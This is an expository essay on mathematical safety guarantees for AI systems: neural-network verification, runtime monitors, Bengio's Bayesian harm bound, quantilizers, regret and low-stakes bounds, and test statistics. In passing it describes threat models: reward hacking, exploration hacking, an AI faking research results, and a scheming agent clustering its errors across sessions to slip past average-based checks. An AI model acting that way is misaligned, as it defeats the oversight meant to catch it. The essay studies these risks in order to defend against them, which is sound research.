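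The specification has to rule out everything the developer means by harm. Such a specification is sometimes easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision. "Harmful advice" from a chatbot is much harder to define, because the harm depends on who receives the advice and what they do with it.

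Finally, the verifier must be correct, and the system it analysed must be the one that runs. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that found it. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

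Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a network's outputs to its inputs, as most neural-network verification does. The verifier starts with a range for each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. If the score for the right answer stays above all the others, the verifier has proved that the network answers correctly for all inputs within the starting ranges.

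These ranges are often too wide. If x lies between 1 and 2, simple range arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always zero. Better methods track how quantities depend on each other. When that isn't enough, the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and checks each one, which can take a very long time.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare thirteen verifiers on a common set of problems. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit, and the networks varied greatly in size. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

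| What the network does | Learned numbers | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controls a simulated drone | 275 | The drone's motion is stable |
| Sorts sentences for a chatbot filter | About 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the right label |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules over ranges of flight conditions |
| Classifies small pictures, using a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays right if every pixel changes slightly |
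| Classifies photographs | 138 million | The label stays right if one or more pixels change |

Some of the 18 problems for the largest network alter only a single pixel, which makes that result less impressive than it looks. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify, and the two in the table were deliberately made small. For the chatbot filter, a larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those lists. It also holds only for lists inside a box drawn around rewordings that the researchers generated, so other rewordings could fall outside it.

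One set of problems came from networks trained to be easy to certify. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255. The verifier had to prove that a network would still name the right class if every value shifted by up to 2. One network classified 83.54% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and the verifier proved the property for 66.04%. On another 6.58% it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. That leaves about 11% that the network classifies correctly but would get wrong after some permitted change.

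Testing cannot replace such a proof, which covers every variant of a picture. If each value can stay the same or go up or down by 1 or 2, a single picture has about 10²¹⁴⁷ variants. But accuracy and the share of certified pictures are lower when the region is wider. When researchers trained the same type of network to withstand shifts of up to 8, it classified only 57.19% of the pictures correctly, and the verifier certified 35.49%.

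The property also doesn't cover a photograph of the same object from another angle, which changes most pixel values by much more than 2. For a new picture, the verifier can prove that small changes won't alter the label, but not that the label is right.

Proofs about controllers need a world model as well. In the drone problem, a second neural network imitates the drone's motion, and the verifier tries to prove that the controller is stable when connected to this imitation. Engineers would need other evidence that the real drone moves the same way.

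Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a case very close to the limit can come out differently on different machines. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require verifiers to supply proofs of the properties they report as verified.

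Proofs about language models are even harder. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to show that the next token (a word or part of a word) predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million learned numbers, stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. At one size of change, this worked for 54% of samples with a safety margin of 1.5, but random checks found cases where the claim was false. With a margin of 2, the checks found no such cases, but the success rate fell to 40%. Because the researchers used samples to check the margin, the result depends partly on testing. It also falls far short of proving that a model won't help somebody make a weapon. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that work on verifying transformers has concentrated on small changes to inputs, and instead seeks bounds on the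 probability of rare unsafe outputs.

### A verified backup for an unverified system

Engineers can avoid analysing the network by using runtime assurance. An unverified AI controller runs the system, and a simple monitor hands control to a simple backup if the system gets too close to a safety limit. The proof covers the monitor, the switch and the backup, and it assumes the AI could do anything its controls allow.

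Suppose an AI system drives a warehouse cart towards a wall. It can increase the cart's speed by at most 1 metre per second each second, and the brakes reduce it by at least 2. A monitor checks the cart ten times a second. If the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, the worst the AI can do before the next check is to accelerate to 2.1, covering 0.205 metres. The brakes would then need

2.1² / (2 × 2) = 1.1025 metres

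to stop the cart. If the wall is more than about 1.31 metres away, the monitor can leave the AI in control until the next check. Otherwise it applies the brakes immediately.

The cart never hits the wall if it starts far enough away. The monitor leaves the AI in control only after checking that the brakes will still be able to stop the cart in time a tenth of a second later. This argument holds regardless of the AI model's size or goals. Safe-distance rules for self-driving cars use similar arithmetic.

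The region still depends on the sensors, the brakes and the AI's inability to tamper with the monitor. If a wet floor halves the braking power, a cart that starts braking at 2.1 metres per second with 1.10 metres left hits the wall at about 1.5 metres per second. Even on a dry floor, the monitor has the drawback that it will sometimes stop a cart the AI was about to stop anyway.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a self-driving car. The main system must follow a full set of driving rules in specified conditions, and monitors check that those conditions still hold. If they don't, a backup takes over that follows fewer rules and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Simply switching off the main system in a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe state.

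Many AI agents have no fallback that can stop harm the way brakes stop a car. If an agent emails a customer database to a stranger, restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure. A monitor would have to evaluate the email before the agent sent it, without a physical quantity to measure, such as the distance to a wall.

### The Bayesian harm bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a monitor that calculates an upper limit on the probability that each action will cause harm before it is taken, and blocks the action if the limit is too high. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that testing before release isn't enough, because tests are spot checks and an AI system might recognise them and behave well only while they last.

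The calculation starts with a list of theories about how the world works. The list can be infinite, as long as the theories can be numbered one by one. Each theory gives a probability for everything the system might observe and for the harm that any action might cause. Each also has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. After every observation, the monitor gives more weight to theories that predicted it well. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

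Averaging the theories' harm probabilities using these weights, as an ordinary forecast would, can be dangerous if the true theory has little weight so far. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The committee will not underestimate the danger if it always uses its most worried member's estimate. But on a long list, some far-fetched theory will almost always predict disaster, so the monitor takes the highest estimate from a shortlist of plausible theories.

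To make the shortlist, the monitor ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Here is an invented example for one proposed action.

| Theory | Current weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 30% |

The weighted average is 2.07%. With α = 0.1, theory C would need a weight of 10% to make the shortlist, so the monitor drops it and the limit is 2%, slightly below the average. With α = 0.04, theory C needs only 4%, so it stays on the shortlist and the limit rises to 30%. A monitor that blocks actions when the limit is above 5% would allow the action in the first case and block it in the second.

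The choice of α therefore matters a great deal, and the theorem shows how small it must be. Let p be the prior weight of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that the developer will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δp, however long the system runs. The proof uses 1 divided by that weight, which starts at 1/p and doesn't increase on average. They compare it to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. Such a price has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value, since otherwise buying the share and waiting for that rise would make money on average. Similarly, 1 divided by the weight has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/(δp).

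If α is smaller than δp, any theory with weight δp or more is always on the shortlist. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is on the shortlist at every step, and the true probability of harm is no higher than the monitor's limit.

If the three theories in the example started with equal weights, a developer who wanted 99% confidence would need α below 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.0033. If the true theory started with a weight of one in a million, α would have to be below one in a hundred million. Almost any theory that predicted harm, even one with a tiny weight, could then block an action.

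A simpler version applies when observations are independent and all come from one fixed distribution. The true theory then eventually has more weight than any other. The monitor can pick the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. If that theory is false, it has less weight than the true one, so its harm probability must be higher. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns also changes what it observes, so the observations may not come from one fixed distribution.

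### Why the result is a probability bound

Two probabilities remain in the result. The monitor limits the chance of harm from each action, and the limit itself can fail with probability δ. Suppose the monitor blocks every action whose limit is above C. Over n actions,

P(any harm) ≤ δ + nC.

With δ = 1%, C = 0.1% and 100 actions, this is 1% + 10% = 11%. δ counts once because the theorem covers all the steps together, but the risk from each action adds up. Harm can happen even if every assumption is true. The cart's monitor, by contrast, rules out a collision in every outcome within its region.

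Bengio and colleagues tried their monitor in a simulated game simple enough for exact calculation. An agent chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards, up to 25 times, and the game explodes if a reward goes above a set level. There are 1,024 theories about the rewards, all with equal prior weight, and the true one is always among them. Over 10,000 games, a monitor with α close to zero blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the monitor did about as well as one that used the ordinary weighted average.

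For 95% confidence in this game, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Larger values often still gave a correct limit, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action's true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, a monitor with a large α usually underestimated it.

Outside such a game, nobody can calculate the weights exactly, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them. Bengio is optimistic that more computing power would improve these estimates, and therefore the limits. The estimates would still contain errors, and both works list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit those errors.

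### Objections and replies

No definition of harm is complete, which is a difficulty for all these proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that developers often have to use a measurable stand-in for harm, and that a stand-in that works in normal conditions can fail once an AI system optimises against it. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is a fair answer to somebody who prefers another approach, but it doesn't help a developer whose safety case depends on a poor definition. More usefully, they suggest starting with narrow specifications, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials.

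The Bayesian approach can include several interpretations of harm among its theories and use the most cautious plausible one. Bengio and colleagues apply this to tampering. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm happens and another predicts whether the system records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both make the same predictions and no observation can favour either. With a small enough α, both are therefore likely to stay on the shortlist. If the true theory treats tampering with the records as harm, the monitor has a chance to block the first attempt, provided someone has included that interpretation among the theories.

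Critics also doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI system could carry out a long plan to take control only if the world were fairly predictable, in which case an accurate enough model must be possible. This reply is incomplete because an AI's ability to predict people doesn't give human auditors a model they can read. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable. The reply also doesn't cover serious accidents, which an AI system can cause without predicting much. Their stronger argument is that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least puts those assumptions in writing, where a regulator can challenge them.

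*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique of the harm bound, focuses on the assumption that the true theory is on the list. It argues that in open-ended settings, checking this assumption means checking that the system has an adequate model of the world. That is much the same as the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. It is as if the operator of an election market had to know every possible winner before relying on the loss limit.

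Another objection in the critique is that the bound has no approximate version that applies when the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues point out that, if observations are independent, the weights then settle on the listed theories closest to the truth. But a theory can be the best available at predicting observations and still badly underestimate harm, so the critique is right that the limit on harm no longer holds.

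The charge of circularity is weaker in a controlled setting. In the simulated game, the researchers could list all 1,024 theories. A warehouse operator could measure the floor when dry, wet and oily, and include a theory for each. The operator would need to know that one of these theories was true, but not which one. No similar list exists for everything an AI agent might do on the internet.

Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but the weights must add up to 1, so theories tend to start with less weight. The developer then has to lower α, which makes the shortlist grow and the monitor block more harmless actions. In future work, Bengio and colleagues hope to replace complete theories with partial explanations of what could go wrong, which might ease this trade-off.

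### Rare events and too many objectives

Some limits would remain even for perfect reasoners. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. A group of N people and AI systems has M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. For each objective, they have to agree on the expected score to within ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

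M × N² × log(1/ε),

even if they all have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the size of the group quadruples it. Nayebi calls this a "no free lunch" principle: trying to encode all human values makes the cost unmanageable, so people have to choose a smaller set.

Rare events cause a separate problem for participants with limited computing power, who have to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two participants' beliefs differ by one part in a million, they may need around a million samples to detect the difference. In Nayebi's worst case, the difference shrinks exponentially as the number of possible situations, D, grows, and the number of samples rises in proportion to e^D. Ignoring constant factors, 30 situations would require about ten trillion samples.

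Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable somewhere in a large task space. The theorem proves only that certain sampling methods can't efficiently find every rare disagreement. Whether an AI system exploits the cases that sampling misses also depends on how developers train it and what they let it do.

These results don't rule out guarantees that rely on structure. The cart's monitor covers every command the AI could give without sampling any of them, because one calculation gives the worst case. Nayebi similarly advises agreeing on a few objectives and concentrating checks on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. A company that makes DNA can compare every order with a fixed list of forbidden sequences, so it doesn't need to wait for a rare order to turn up in a sample. That check is exact and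 takes little computation, but it doesn't protect against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

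## Guarantees on average error, and when errors can be corrected

Some theorems about learning and decision-making limit total or average error without requiring a forecast of events. They hold for every sequence of events or every way of measuring harm, much as the market maker's loss limit holds for every sequence of trades. But a single decision can still do a great deal of damage, so the theorems' value in a safety case depends on whether people can correct errors.

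### Regret

Suppose a company has ten AI models that screen payments for fraud, and it must choose which one to follow for each payment. It doesn't know which model is best, and fraudsters may adapt to its choices. In online learning theory, each model is called an expert and each payment is a round. There are n experts and T rounds, and after each round the company learns every expert's loss, which is between 0 and 1. The company's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the expert that did best over all T rounds.

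The company has to choose at random. If it followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew the rule could make the chosen expert lose 1 in every round and the others lose nothing. Over 10,000 rounds the company would lose 10,000, while the best of the ten experts would lose at most 1,000.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out a standard method called Hedge. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round the company picks an expert with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a small positive number. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the bound

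expected regret ≤ √(2T ln n).

The proof follows the total weight of all the experts. Each round multiplies it by at most exp(−η × the company's expected loss + η²/2). After T rounds, the total is still at least as large as the best expert's own weight, which is exp(−η × that expert's total loss). Taking logarithms and rearranging,

expected regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2,

and choosing η = √(2 ln n / T) gives Seldin's bound. For ten experts, the limits are as follows.

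| Rounds | Limit on expected regret | Limit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.5 | 0.215 |
| 10,000 | 214.6 | 0.0215 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,146 | 0.00215 |

The limit per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the company does almost as well as if it had known the best expert from the start. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that the limit holds whenever losses have a known maximum, and that no algorithm can beat the √(T ln n) rate in the worst case. The word "expected" refers to the company's own random choices, whose probabilities it knows.

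Regret is a comparison, however. If all ten models miss the same fraud, the company loses the money but its regret doesn't rise.

### How one ruinous round fits inside the bound

A single round can add at most 1 to the regret, and the bound for 10,000 rounds is 214.6. If a loss of 1 means bankruptcy, the company could go bankrupt in the first round without exceeding the bound.

The same problem shows up in dollars. If a screening error costs at most $100, the limit over 10,000 payments is $21,460. Now suppose that one of those payments is a $1 million property purchase. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) gives a version of the bound in which each round t has its own maximum loss λₜ. With the same constant as before, the limit becomes

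√(2 ln n × Σ λₜ²),

which is about $2.15 million. But the losses from all 10,000 payments together can't exceed $2 million, so the bound no longer tells the company anything. Because the formula squares each maximum, the one large payment outweighs the 9,999 small ones.

### Quantilizers

Hedge works only if someone can measure the loss after each round. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design for cases where nobody can write down everything that counts as harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that an AI system that maximises its stock market profits might cause a crash, because its goal includes only money.

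Taylor's quantilizer starts from a baseline probability distribution that the developer trusts, such as how likely a human trader would be to choose each action. It ranks the actions by the stated goal, keeps the best ones until their baseline probabilities add up to q, and picks one of these at random, weighted by baseline probability.

Let D(a) be the probability that the baseline chooses action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total baseline probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, a property that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. If c(a) is the cost of action a and is never negative, then

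Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's. With q = 0.1 and an expected baseline cost of 0.001, the limit is 0.01. The 1/q bound holds for every cost function, so the developer only has to show that the baseline causes little harm and doesn't have to define harm.

For example, suppose a human trader is equally likely to pick any of 1,000 trading plans. One plan would crash the market, at a cost of 1, and the others would cost nothing. If the plan that crashes the market is also the most profitable, the expected cost reaches its limit at every q in this table.

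| Fraction kept (q) | Plans kept | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares q to a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on loss does better at the stated goal. Carey adds that a strategy's possible loss has no limit if it ever takes an action that the baseline never takes. Language model developers often use a looser restraint, a penalty for straying too far from an earlier model's behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that this penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where very large errors are not extremely rare.

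*Explained simply quantilizers* suggests an easier approximation, which is to sample N actions from the baseline and take the best. An action a can be chosen only if it is in the sample, which has probability at most N × D(a), so the expected cost is at most N times the baseline's.

A limit on losses doesn't ensure any benefit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes an experiment in which researchers scored each option by its true value plus an error, then chose the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 options. As the number of options grew, the chosen option's true value rose steadily when the errors were normally distributed, but never rose significantly above zero with the heaviest-tailed errors.

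Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading goals. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. The quantilizers beat ordinary optimisers at the true goal in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game. They only approximated the quantilizers described in the theory, because Carey didn't have the exact baseline probabilities and trained neural networks on samples of human play instead.

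### Unsafe baselines and repeated choices

A limit set as a multiple of the baseline's expected cost is no use when that cost is high. For example, if the baseline's expected cost is 0.2 and q = 0.1, the limit is 2, which excludes nothing if the worst possible cost is 1.

The baseline can also look safer than it is if the hidden benefits of some actions offset the hidden harms of others. Suppose 1% of a trader's plans do $100 million of unnoticed harm and another 1% do $100 million of unnoticed good. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might keep only the harmful plans. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation of the baseline keeps any guarantee.

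Repeated choices cause a different problem. Suppose buying a certain share is always in the most profitable 10% of actions, and a human trader buys it one day in ten. A single purchase is harmless, but buying it ten days in a row would crash the market. The human would do this by chance in about one in ten billion ten-day periods. A quantilizer that chooses afresh each day with q = 0.1 would buy the share every day, and so would crash the market within ten days.

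If harms add up from day to day, the total expected harm is still at most ten times the baseline's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions under a similar assumption, with an unknown penalty in the reward. Another solution is to choose a plan for the whole period at once, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once. But the developer then needs a baseline of whole plans, and the best tenth of those may be only slightly better than average.

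A quantilizer might also build another AI system that isn't a quantilizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if the baseline made that very unlikely. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method in the systems it builds. The 1/q limit applies here too, but human engineers build optimisers quite often. If they did so in one project in fifty, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do so in up to one project in five.

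### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when limits on average error are enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If a few bad decisions could do serious harm before retraining takes effect, the situation is high-stakes.

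Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make to the total value achieved, assuming the system behaves well ever after. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before new data affects the system's behaviour. Christiano's goal is for the total value over T decisions to fall short of a well-behaved system's by at most a constant times

ρk√T.

This is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. A decision that let the system disable its own retraining would make ρ very large, because ρ counts lasting consequences.

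Suppose each decision can lose at most $100 and retraining takes effect after 50 decisions, so ρk is $5,000. Ignoring the constant, the limit over 10,000 decisions is $500,000, half of the $1 million at stake. Over a million decisions it is $5 million out of $100 million, or 5%.

The proof of such a limit requires a bowl-shaped loss function, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them but argues for it only informally. The training objective also has to score bad decisions as bad. Christiano warns that otherwise things could get worse through thousands of small changes that no human understands, even though each decision is low-stakes.

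### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. People may not be able to judge the agent's work directly, so two AI systems debate it during training. One breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A simulated human judge decides the small questions that remain, and the result determines the reward.

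The safety case has to show that training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play, and that debaters who play that well are wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. It also has to show that continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level, ε, and that an agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Allowing for errors that debate misses changes Christiano's limit to a constant times

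ρk√T + ρε′T.

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so its average per decision never shrinks. With ρ = $100 and ε′ = 1%, it adds $1 million over a million decisions, again ignoring the constant. Retraining can't remove errors that the reward doesn't detect.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues limit the agent's access. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. A checker model debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does the most harm a hostile agent could make it do, and argue that sabotage would still take at least Z bad actions in one session.

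Whether the agent can reach Z depends on how its errors cluster. Suppose Z is 30, ε is 1% and the agent takes 1,000 actions per session, so it makes ten errors per session on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a session is about one in five million. But if the 1% is only an average over many sessions, an agent could make 30 errors in every third session and none in the others. A scheming agent would have a reason to do this, so the developer needs evidence about individual sessions as well as the average.

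Errors could also build up across sessions, for instance through slightly misleading statements in many papers. Resetting the datacentre makes such errors harder to coordinate, but Buhl and colleagues accept that copies of the same model might coordinate them without communicating.

In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails because a few errors are enough to cause a disaster. The third fails too, because retraining would come too late. The developer would need other evidence that the agent won't start behaving badly after behaving well in training. Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong case even in the low-stakes setting. One major problem is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them.

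### Probably approximately aligned policies

Some decisions affect a whole society and are hard to reverse. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) consider an AI agent that repeatedly chooses policies such as tax rates. They combine people's satisfaction into one score for each period and give later periods less weight. They call a way of choosing actions "probably approximately aligned" if, from any starting situation, its expected total score is within ε of the best achievable, with probability at least 1 − δ.

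They prove that such a policy exists if the agent's world model is accurate enough, but the required accuracy is very high. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, each period counts 90% as much as the one before, and ε is a tenth of the possible range. If the model gives an event a 50% chance, the true chance can differ by only about 0.025 percentage points, and the model must be comparably accurate for every action in every situation. The Bayesian harm bound, by contrast, requires only that the true theory is among those being considered.

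Berdoz and Wattenhofer consider this too demanding for most real settings, so they also define a weaker notion, the safe policy. With high probability, a safe policy takes only actions after which the best possible subsequent choices would still achieve an expected total score of at least ω. Such a policy can take poor actions as long as society can still recover from them.

This method can start with any AI system. A program estimates the long-run score after each action, subtracts a margin for errors in the world model and in sampling, and blocks any action whose adjusted score is too low. If the world model is poor, the margin may be so large that the program blocks every action and the agent stops. Stopping may do harm if nobody else is ready to govern.

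The safe policy still relies on an average. Suppose total scores run from 0 to 10 and ω is 5. An action with a 99% chance of leading to a future worth 9 and a 1% chance of leading to one worth 0 has an expected value of 8.91. This is above ω, so the definition allows the action despite the 1% chance of ruin.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a fallback in a similar way while an agent is still learning. It keeps a running estimate of the cost so far plus the cost of handing control permanently to a trusted earlier policy, assuming the most pessimistic model of the environment that fits the data. If the next action would bring this estimate to a limit d, the earlier policy takes over. The expected total cost, with later costs counting for less, stays below d, but the cost of a single run can exceed d.

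### Whether an error can be reversed in time

A developer can decide whether a limit on average error is enough by asking whether someone can reverse a single error before it matters. For the agent that pays suppliers, the answer depends partly on when the company checks payments. The agent makes 20,000 payments a year, or about 385 a week. If each can be up to $1,000 and staff check them weekly, about $385,000 could be paid out before anyone notices a fault. If the bank holds each payment until staff have checked it, they can cancel a wrong one at almost no cost.

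Delay doesn't help if the checker can't recognise the error, or if the agent can release the payment itself. Some actions can't be undone, such as publishing instructions for making a pathogen. The developer must prevent these actions or show that the chance of them is acceptably small.

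## Estimating the probability of harm from tests

The obvious way to show that a system is unlikely to make an irreversible error is to run it many times and count the failures. Even if there are none, we can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but this limit shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the p that makes this chance exactly 5%. Any higher failure rate would have made a clean record even less likely, so the tester rejects it. Taking logarithms,

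n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If one trial fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

If the agent that pays suppliers gets all 20,000 of a year's payments right, the company can claim an error rate below 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. That record provides little evidence about very rare, expensive errors. At the company where one payment in a million goes wrong at a cost of $100,300, supporting a limit of one in a million would take 3 million payments without such an error, or 150 years of records.

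For a system that runs continuously, t hours without a failure support a failure rate below 3/t per hour. The target usually quoted for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in 10⁹ hours, which would take about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or 342,000 years, to support. Running a thousand copies in parallel would shorten this to 342 years, and running a million would shorten it to about four months, but only if all the copies could be given realistic and independent work.

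The 95% means that a tester who always uses this method will set the limit too low in at most 5% of cases. The probability that this particular system meets the limit also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the tests.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work out what an observer should believe who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

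t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So a program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would have to watch it run for 10⁹ hours before it had an even chance of lasting another 10⁹.

An observer with strong prior beliefs can claim more, but the claim then comes mostly from those beliefs rather than from the tests. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours, but is prepared to test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting.

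A developer might base that belief on its record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe releases in a row, that is 6/7, or about 86%. Even this estimate assumes that the sixth product resembles the first five, which is doubtful for an AI model with new abilities.

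Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

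They also examine two ways to shorten the tests. One is to fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. For one experimental program, they calculate that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Progress slows because testing tends to find the frequent bugs first and the rare ones later. Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to restart the count of failure-free hours after each one.

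The other idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish the independence. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than they would expect if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Testing often won't reveal these joint failures. If two versions fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Similarly, a developer who uses one AI model to check another can't multiply their failure rates without evidence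 that they fail on different inputs.

Butler and Finelli's arithmetic allows an exception for systems that receive few inputs, each of which is quick to test. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to their target would take about 1.3 years. Many uses of AI models are closer to this case than to a flight computer, since a developer can run a million conversations in parallel. For AI, the harder problem is usually making the tests resemble real use.

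### What a clean record assumes

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they are drawn from the conditions of use, and that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes how easily language models violate such assumptions.

Tests may not be independent if they are different wordings of the same scenario. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios, words each one in 20 ways, and sees no failures in the 2,000 tests. If the tests were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate. But if the model would fail either on every wording of a scenario or on none, the developer has run only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3%.

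Engineers call the second requirement a match with the operational profile, which is a list of the situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. The failure rate is the sum, over all situations, of each situation's frequency times the chance of failing in it. Two users of the same model can therefore have very different failure rates. If a payment agent gets 1% of foreign invoices and 0.01% of domestic ones wrong, its error rate is about 0.02% at a company where 1% of invoices are foreign and about 0.5% at one where half are.

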